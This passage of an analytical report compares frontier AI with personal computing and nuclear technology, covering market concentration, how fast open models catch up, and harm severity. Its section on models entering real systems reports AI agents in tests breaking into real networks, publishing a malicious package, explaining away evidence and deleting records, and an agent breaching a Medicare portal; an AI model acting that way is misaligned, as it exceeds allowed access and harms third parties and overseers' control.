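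Revenue offers a rough check for late 2026. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, and The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's at about $50 billion a month later. If all other developers together earned $50 billion from models, spread over many small firms, the index would be about 2,770. Parekh puts OpenAI's revenue at about $70 billion, which according to Axios counts sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. That would raise the index to about 2,840. The $50 billion for other developers is a guess, but with the lower OpenAI figure, they would have to earn more than $93 billion, with no large firm among them, to bring the index below 1,800.

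A market leader can lose share quickly even when the HHI is high. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI lost half its share in about eighteen months, whereas Microsoft kept its lead in operating systems for decades. The model market has few sellers, but so far customers have been willing to switch between them.

### Whether scale will reduce the number of developers

Korinek and Vipra give the main economic reasons to expect the number of developers to fall. Training is a large fixed cost, adapting a model to a particular use is a smaller one, and each answer then costs little. One model can also serve many industries, an advantage economists call economies of scope. As the cost of training rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which creates "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it or the cost of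 training would grow faster.

Their point amounts to a limit on the number of frontier developers. If developers together earn R a year after paying to run their models, and each has to spend F a year to stay at the frontier, then at most R/F developers can cover their costs. The limit rises only if R grows faster than F. The computing cost of training, which is part of F, had been growing about threefold a year. Revenue before running costs are subtracted has grown at least as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

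On this evidence, rising costs have not yet reduced the number of developers. But the test is crude, because some revenue is spent on running models and the two most successful firms may not represent the rest. Growth has also become less even, with OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly flat in the two months to the end of November.

Korinek and Vipra also ask whether the market might "tip" to one firm, as some markets for online platforms did after years of losses and fierce competition. Those markets tipped partly because of network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Microsoft benefited from a strong network effect, since users wanted the operating system with the most software and software companies wanted the one with the most users. The effect is much weaker for AI models, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Developers do learn from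 their users' data, but Korinek and Vipra don't think it is the main source of improvement. Users' habits may protect the leading firm more than network effects or data do.

AI may have another barrier to entry that neither personal computing nor nuclear power had to the same degree. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, and so may pull further ahead each time. Anthropic appears to take this seriously. Mowshowitz, who read its share prospectus closely, says that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the effect is strong, even a newcomer with unlimited money might be unable to catch up. The effect would be weaker if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

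### Why a good model may not be enough

Azoulay and colleagues, three economists writing in 2024, doubted that a good model would be enough to get into the market. They rely on a theory that the economist David Teece published in 1986. Who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy the knowledge behind it, and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to turn that knowledge into a business. For AI models they list six:

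- computing for training
- the capacity to serve a model to customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users that improves the model

Azoulay and colleagues think knowledge will be hard for AI companies to keep to themselves. In March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access to its Llama model, someone put the weights online. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept buying from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers infer that complementary assets protect the leaders more than secrecy does, and that those firms will be able to confine newcomers to building products, much as Apple and Google confined other companies to writing apps for their phones.

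They see two ways their prediction could be wrong. A "rogue" technology giant might give its models away, as Meta was then promising to do, to weaken its rivals. But that would not give anyone else the computing power to train the next model, and it might lead even more startups to build products instead of models, by making models less profitable. The second possibility is that nobody yet knows which assets will matter most. A few firms would still dominate in that case, but they might be new ones.

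The theory has predicted the number of firms well, but has been less accurate about who controls the assets. Computing power is first on its list of assets, yet Amazon and Google have rented it to Anthropic even though they sell models themselves. When several incumbents own the same asset and each wants a large customer, none of them can easily keep a newcomer out. That would change if the cloud companies merged, or if computing power became so scarce that they kept it for their own models.

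### Container ships or microprocessors

Neumann made a similar forecast in 2025. He accepts that AI may change the world but asks who will make money from it, and he thinks the shipping container is the better precedent.

In 1956 Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship. Containers could move between ships, trains and lorries without being unpacked, and the savings were obvious to everyone in the business. Once the idea looked workable, around 1965, every large shipping line adopted it. The industry spent some $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972, built more than it could fill, and fought a price war that ended in mergers and cartels. McLean sold out in January 1969. Neumann found only one other person who became rich from containers themselves. Most of the benefit went to companies that shipped goods, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to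 their customers.

Neumann argues that AI differs from the microprocessor because large firms saw it coming. A new firm needs time to build up defences, such as loyal customers or control of a standard, and it gets that time only if large firms ignore it. The New York Times mentioned personal computers only four times in all of 1976. In 2025 AI was impossible to avoid, and every large technology company had a plan for it. Neumann therefore expects a few model companies, "each funded and owned by the largest tech companies". He also expects companies that build products on these models to do badly, because if one becomes valuable, its model supplier can raise prices or launch a competing product. He would reconsider if people could train a language model on a laptop, since experiments would then be as cheap as they were for Wozniak.

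The incumbents were less well prepared than Neumann suggests. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but according to Korinek and Vipra, both of Google's AI laboratories "were caught by surprise" by how fast such models took off. OpenAI had bet on them since 2018, which gave it about four years before ChatGPT made the opportunity obvious, nearly as long as Apple had before IBM arrived. The surprise ended in late 2022, so Neumann's argument applies much better to firms founded after that date.

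Investors in startups had made the opposite case two years earlier. Casado (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI (presentation)*, explains why older kinds of AI had mostly enriched large companies. A self-driving car has to handle many rare situations correctly, and a startup that could not automate them had to hire people, which kept its costs high. With generative AI, small errors often don't matter, as in fiction or games, or users correct them at no cost to the company. Generative AI can also be far cheaper and faster than human work. Casado compares a graphic artist who charges $100 and takes an hour with a model that makes the picture in one second for a tenth of a cent. He expects "a new wave of iconic companies", like those that followed the microchip and the internet.

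Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which profits if he is right. His argument is incomplete because a large fall in cost shows how valuable a technology will be, but not who will get that value. Shipping containers, for example, cut costs enormously, and the savings went to customers.

### New firms in 2026

Anthropic is the best evidence for the investors. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Fortune (2026) put its annualised revenue at $47 billion in May, when it seemed to have already overtaken OpenAI. By the end of October the figure was $81 billion. The stock market values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Parekh. OpenAI was worth $157 billion in October 2024. Neumann told investors in 2025 that it was too late to buy into model companies. On paper, those who ignored him have done very well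 so far, though container lines also looked like good investments in the late 1960s.

His prediction about ownership has partly come true. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both helped fund Anthropic. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The "strategic business partners" mostly hold shares without votes. They can still put pressure on Anthropic as its suppliers, but they can't run it as a subsidiary.

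Firms that started after ChatGPT have found it harder to enter the market without a wealthy backer. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model was among the three best in the world. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though very few people can spend that much. SpaceX, another Musk company, now rents computing capacity to a competitor, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month. Moonshot, the Chinese startup behind Kimi K3, has funding from Alibaba and Tencent. Other startups gave up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

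The evidence on products is mixed. Aigazine reports that businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, slightly more than half of the $37 billion they spent on generative AI, so startups have a large market to enter. But Menlo Ventures (2025) left out AI features that established companies add to their existing software, which makes those companies look smaller than they are. In the a16z survey of large companies, Microsoft still dominated applications.

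Model developers are also moving into products, as Neumann predicted. The coding program Cursor now competes with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also supply it with models. A product company can start with little money, but its main supplier can also become its main competitor.

A $10 million licence would shut most startups out of the market for AI products but add almost nothing to the costs of a model developer that owes $70.7 billion for computing in a single year.

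## Diffusion: how fast others catch up

A company that can't afford to build a frontier model can still get the same ability later, either by waiting until it costs less or by downloading a model that somebody else paid to train.

Diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology, can mean that more actors become able to make the technology or that more people use it. Most people in France use nuclear electricity, for example, but only a handful of companies worldwide can build a reactor. Open-weight AI models add a case in between. Someone who downloads one can modify it and run it privately, much as its developer can, but usually couldn't train its successor.

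### Bombs, computers and models

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Eight decades later, nine states have nuclear weapons. Getting the material for a bomb was a bigger obstacle than learning how to build one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make the plutonium. Politics also slowed the spread. Japan and Germany could probably build a bomb but have chosen not to, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

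Computers spread because they became cheaper. In 2011 Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps rank the world's supercomputers, estimated that Apple's iPad 2 could match a version of the Cray-2, the fastest machine of 1985. Computing power that cost millions of dollars in 1985 was available in a $500 tablet 26 years later.

AI has spread faster than either personal computing or nuclear technology. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The second country to build an atomic bomb did so four years after the first. The comparison is imperfect because a country either has a working bomb or doesn't, while an AI developer can match a months-old frontier model and still be behind the current one.

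### How the ability to build AI spreads

Leading developers publish some of their methods, and rivals can often work out the rest once they know something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that worked through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had similar models within months.

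Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, but they move to the leading developers as well as away from them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the leaders may gain more people than they lose. A rival that learns a method also has to train a new model with it, which takes perhaps three months, and the leaders keep working during that time.

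Releasing a model's weights gives others much more than a method, because anyone who downloads them can skip training. Nobody can recall the copies, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can also remove the safeguards.

Stealing a model's weights would let the thief catch up immediately, as releasing them does for everyone. But the thief would catch up only to that model and would still need chips to run it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists measures against proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. They include making weights and algorithmic secrets hard to steal, and limiting the release of powerful models' weights.

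A rival can also learn from a model it can only query, by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. The industry calls this distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times for this purpose. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing the same with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model.

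Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Developers can also refuse to sell access to their best models, which would leave rivals with weaker ones to learn from.

The remaining routes don't require a leak, because they make training cheaper for everyone. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed result in image recognition 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Chips improving at the traditional rate, Moore's law, would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, these gains would have cut the cost of the same result about 480-fold.

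### How many months behind

To measure the delay, researchers usually take the best open-weight model on a given day and look up when a closed model first did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on an index of general ability 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a figure from launch day understates the usual gap.

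Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026, and found a gap of four months. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up when the two scores are too close to separate. Without that assumption, the gap is six months.

Tests that developers can't see in advance show longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily to well-known tests.

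UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months that October.

| Source | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 |
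| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General, some tests private | 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

A model can be close to the frontier overall and still far behind on a particular dangerous capability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

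It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it moves in cycles, widening when a leading developer makes a breakthrough and narrowing as others work out how it was done. In their data, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and later 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading models built for long tasks on a computer. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each era, which fits the 4.8-month figure better than the 6-month one. However, Epoch AI's average gap rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in 2026.

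In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the scores on one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not trust the line, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months the whole time. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, using a different index from the same testing company.

The best open-weight models are also too big for a home computer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 2.2 terabytes, while a top gaming chip holds 32 gigabytes. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models small enough to fit on one such chip, which costs under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true delay may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. This is the best evidence for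 Karpathy's forecast that AI will move from shared machines to people's desks, which has partly happened for abilities at last year's level.

### What a sixfold gain each year would mean

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to estimate how quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper to create. Any single test soon becomes too easy to track progress, so they put many tests on one scale. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

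score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises for that test. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and compared each model's capability with the computing used to train it. According to Epoch AI, where most of them work, developers each year need about one-sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability.

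Suppose that an ability costs $1 billion to create today and that the cost falls in step. After t years it is

$1 billion / 6^t,

or $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three. It reaches $1 million when 6^t = 1,000, so

t = ln(1000) / ln(6) ≈ 6.91 / 1.79 ≈ 3.9 years.

A project that only a giant company could pay for would then be within reach of a small one. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

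- The gains continue at the same rate for four years.
- Computing costs the same per operation throughout, and staff, data and failed experiments get cheaper along with the training run.
- The latecomer knows the efficient methods, even if the leaders keep them secret.
- Those methods save as much in a small training run as in a large one. Epoch AI notes that some, including the design behind today's language models, save more in large runs.
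- A general index measures the ability that matters.

Most of these make 3.9 years look too short. Cheaper chips would shorten the time, to 3.2 years at the Moore's law rate that Hernandez and Brown used. The result also depends heavily on the estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year. If efficiency only doubled every 16 months, as it did in image recognition, the same fall would take about 13 years. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a rate that would cut the time to 1.7 years. A commenter there adds that training is no longer the whole cost, because newer models get some of their ability from extra computing each time they answer.

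### Why the same few developers stay ahead

Better methods help the leaders too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, where a given ability takes less computing to reach, from a performance effect, where the same amount of computing produces greater ability. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for training data. By the time a smaller developer reaches a given ability, the same improvements have already taken the largest developer further.

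A simple model shows how this can go on indefinitely. Suppose that a follower always has 1/r of the leader's computing, that both spend g times more each year, and that methods improve sixfold a year for both. The follower then trails by

ln(r) / ln(6g) years.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, so we take r = 10. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing spending grows fourfold a year, so we take g = 4. The delay is then ln(10)/ln(24), or about nine months. It stays at nine months as long as the ratio holds, while any fixed ability gets cheaper every year.

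Epoch AI measured a shorter average gap of four months. By the same formula, a four-month delay puts the follower at a threefold disadvantage rather than a tenfold one. Copying and distillation might explain the difference, and Epoch AI separately guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. This check is rough because the tenfold figure covers all of the companies' computing, not just training.

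Customers have a reason to keep paying the leaders. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

A company can stay ahead of its competitors for decades and earn well from it, but how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, even when better models exist. If some level of ability lets a small group do great harm, the leader's building a better model does not stop everyone else from getting models that reach that level.

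### How far use has spread

The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and in 51% in 2000. AI has spread through workplaces faster, at least for occasional use. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Only 16% used it daily. Census figures reported by Fortune in December show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases much of its argument on this kind of slow adoption.

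Price is becoming less of an obstacle. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, gives an example from November. Muse Ember, a small Meta model, scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability at $0.14 per task. Muse Wonder, a larger Meta model, scored 44 but cost $6.95 per task, about fifty times as much. Ember is weak on factual knowledge, answering only 21% of questions correctly and declining to answer 64%. Still, a business can use it for cents per task without Meta releasing the weights.

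Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from adopting a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the wide use of machine tools in American industry and a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan did not, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers in the United States and its larger supply of trained software engineers.

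Ding's argument favours the computing comparison, since computers made countries richer by spreading. But he draws on a few cases that each took decades, and they concern economic strength, whereas the first country to build an atomic bomb gained a military advantage that civilian adoption could not have given it. Being first might also matter more for AI than for machine tools if AI speeds up AI research.

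### What a restriction can achieve

A government that restricts who can have a capability mostly delays its spread. UK AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Four to seven months may be long enough to repair a popular program but is much too short to replace the old computers in a country's hospitals.

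A ban on releasing weights would delay diffusion less if only one country imposed it. If the United States had forbidden its own developers to release weights in 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available in December, and it was about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

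Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked for decades partly because each new state has to make or obtain its own plutonium or enriched uranium. AI can spread in more ways. Even with perfect security against theft and a ban on open weights, other researchers could still discover cheaper algorithms for themselves. As algorithms improve, a rule covering only training runs above a fixed amount of computing would also miss more capable models every year. On the sixfold estimate, a restriction that relied only on an ability costing $1 billion would have about four years before the cost fell to $1 million.

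Restricting the use of AI harms the firms and people who would have benefited, and if Ding is right, it weakens the country that imposes the restriction. But a government can restrict the development of new models without slowing the use of existing ones. A small firm can sort its invoices with Muse Ember whether or not the state licenses the next frontier model. This approach stops working once models that anyone can download have the dangerous ability.

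## Severity of harm: many small failures or a few disasters

Whether it is worth delaying the spread of an AI ability depends on how much harm people could do with it. If AI is like personal computing, harm will be frequent but limited. When a program crashes or a criminal finds a security hole in it, the vendor issues a patch, users install it, and the process repeats a month later. If AI is like nuclear technology, serious failures will be rare but will do irreversible damage, so preventing them matters far more than responding well. Ukraine still keeps people from settling in the zone around Chernobyl, forty years after the reactor there exploded.

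Computing has also had large-scale failures. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, by the White House's estimate. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. But most of the firms involved restored their systems within days or weeks.

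### Two ways to lose $10 billion a year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one technology causes 1,000 incidents a year that cost $10 million each. Another causes no small incidents but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is close to a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The expected yearly loss is the same for both:

1,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

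1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The frequent incidents are much easier to manage. After a year, officials have 1,000 cases to study. If they require a fix and the next year brings 500 incidents, they can be confident that the underlying rate fell, because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 60 if the incidents are independent. Insurers can price the risk, and courts can make the responsible firms pay damages.

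With the rare disaster, nothing happens in most years whatever officials do. If the yearly chance is one in 1,000, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.999^10, or 99%. If the chance is really ten times higher, it is 0.99^10, or 90%. A quiet decade therefore gives officials almost no idea which figure is right. To rule out a yearly chance above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, they would need n quiet years, where

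0.999^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000.

They can't learn by trial and error, since the only informative error is the disaster itself.

Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1.2 trillion, as Anthropic is, caused a $10 trillion loss, its shareholders would lose their investment and the victims would bear the rest. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the company's own expected cost is $1.2 billion a year instead of $10 billion, so it has a reason to spend too little on prevention even if it understands the risk perfectly.

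### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, and that people can stop once they notice it. Misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control is when an AI system keeps acting against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

| Kind of harm | Closest case in computing | Closest nuclear case |
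|---|---|---|
| Accident | CrowdStrike's faulty update | A reactor meltdown |
| Misuse | NotPetya | A terrorist group with a bomb |
| Loss of control | The Morris worm of 1988 | None |

Most AI accidents so far resemble personal computing failures. ASD (2026), a notice from Australia's signals intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. An AI accident is more like a nuclear one when the AI runs something already dangerous, such as an electricity grid.

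For misuse, the relevant nuclear comparison is to weapons rather than power stations. Whether AI misuse is more like computing or nuclear weapons depends on what the attacker gets from the model. The computing comparison fits better if the model helps someone steal passwords, because a company can replace them. The weapons comparison fits better if it helps someone make a contagious virus, because nobody can recall the virus once it is released.

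Neither personal computing nor nuclear technology offers a good precedent for losing control of an AI system. Robert Morris, a graduate student, meant his worm to spread quietly between computers, but a design mistake made it copy itself so often that it disabled thousands of them, and he couldn't stop it. Still, the worm followed fixed instructions, and administrators had a remedy within days. Operators can also lose control of a nuclear reactor, but the reactor doesn't adapt to their efforts to shut it down. An AI system that tried to get around its controls could respond to each attempt to stop it.

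### Hacking: from patches to break-ins

The best evidence from 2026 concerns hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic treated it more like a dangerous material than a software product. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk.

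Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools.

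So far this supports the computing prediction. A more capable model led to a burst of patching, partly because defenders had it first. Epoch AI expected that if access became wide, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

Attackers took some months to catch up. Experts had seen record patching but no matching rise in exploitation when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual report on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that lets an AI model, often a cheap open-weight one, run hacking tools by itself.

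The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human ones, but the centre found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the centre had seen. This is almost exactly what we would expect if frontier AI is like personal computing.

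A test published on 1 December is less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the hardest simulation any model had completed was an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

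Given only a goal, the models devised new techniques to reach it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs.

The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, one Windows protection was off, and the network had no human defenders. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models skip a stage of the attack. Even so, the result makes November's finding, which described what attackers were doing with cheap models, less reassuring. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, attackers could have this ability without safeguards by the middle of 2027. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could kill people, unlike most break-ins, though a country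 could still repair its computers afterwards. The likely harm is growing but still fits the pattern of computing, and so far it is much smaller than a $10 trillion loss.

### Models that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most used basic means, such as passwords left exposed.

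Anthropic published the most detailed account in September. It covers four incidents across seven test runs. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, and signing up for one required a phone number. It searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number but found none it could use, so it used a free email service instead. It opened an account with that address at PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

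In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic reran the episode from several points with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise because it shared its name with the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

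In July Anthropic had called these episodes closer to operational failures. By September it also attributed them to misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. No one tried and failed to stop the models. Anthropic's staff did not notice the episodes at the time, and identified one from January only in August. The episodes were accidents, but they included behaviour that would make a loss of control more likely, such as looking for money and explaining away evidence.

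The breach in Australia happened outside a hacking test. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Officials noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

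The damage in all of these cases was limited, as the computing comparison predicts. Someone who prefers the nuclear comparison can reply that these incidents were near misses, because the same recklessness would be much more dangerous in a model with access to a hospital's equipment or a power company's controls. That worry is reasonable, but the incidents support it only if small and large failures have the same causes, which nobody has shown.

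### Biological misuse

An engineered epidemic is the misuse that would best match the nuclear comparison's prediction of a few disasters. It could kill millions of people, and no vendor could patch it. The evidence on whether AI makes such an epidemic more likely comes mostly from tests of knowledge and planning.

By 2025, AI had become a real help with written work. SecureBio, a non-profit, and its partners wrote a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. In an Anthropic trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training to make such a weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025.

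Laboratory work gave a different result. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, randomly assigning them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible.

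Both results make sense if the hard part is manual skill, which written answers convey poorly. A similar obstacle slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country with a design still needed plutonium. But all of these studies used 2025 models, and far more capable ones have appeared since. They also tested novices or written plans, while the people most able to cause an epidemic may be trained biologists who need help with only one step. The possible severity of such an attack supports the nuclear comparison. The evidence does not establish how likely an attack is, but it would be unacceptable to wait for one to find out.

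### How nuclear engineers deal with rare failures

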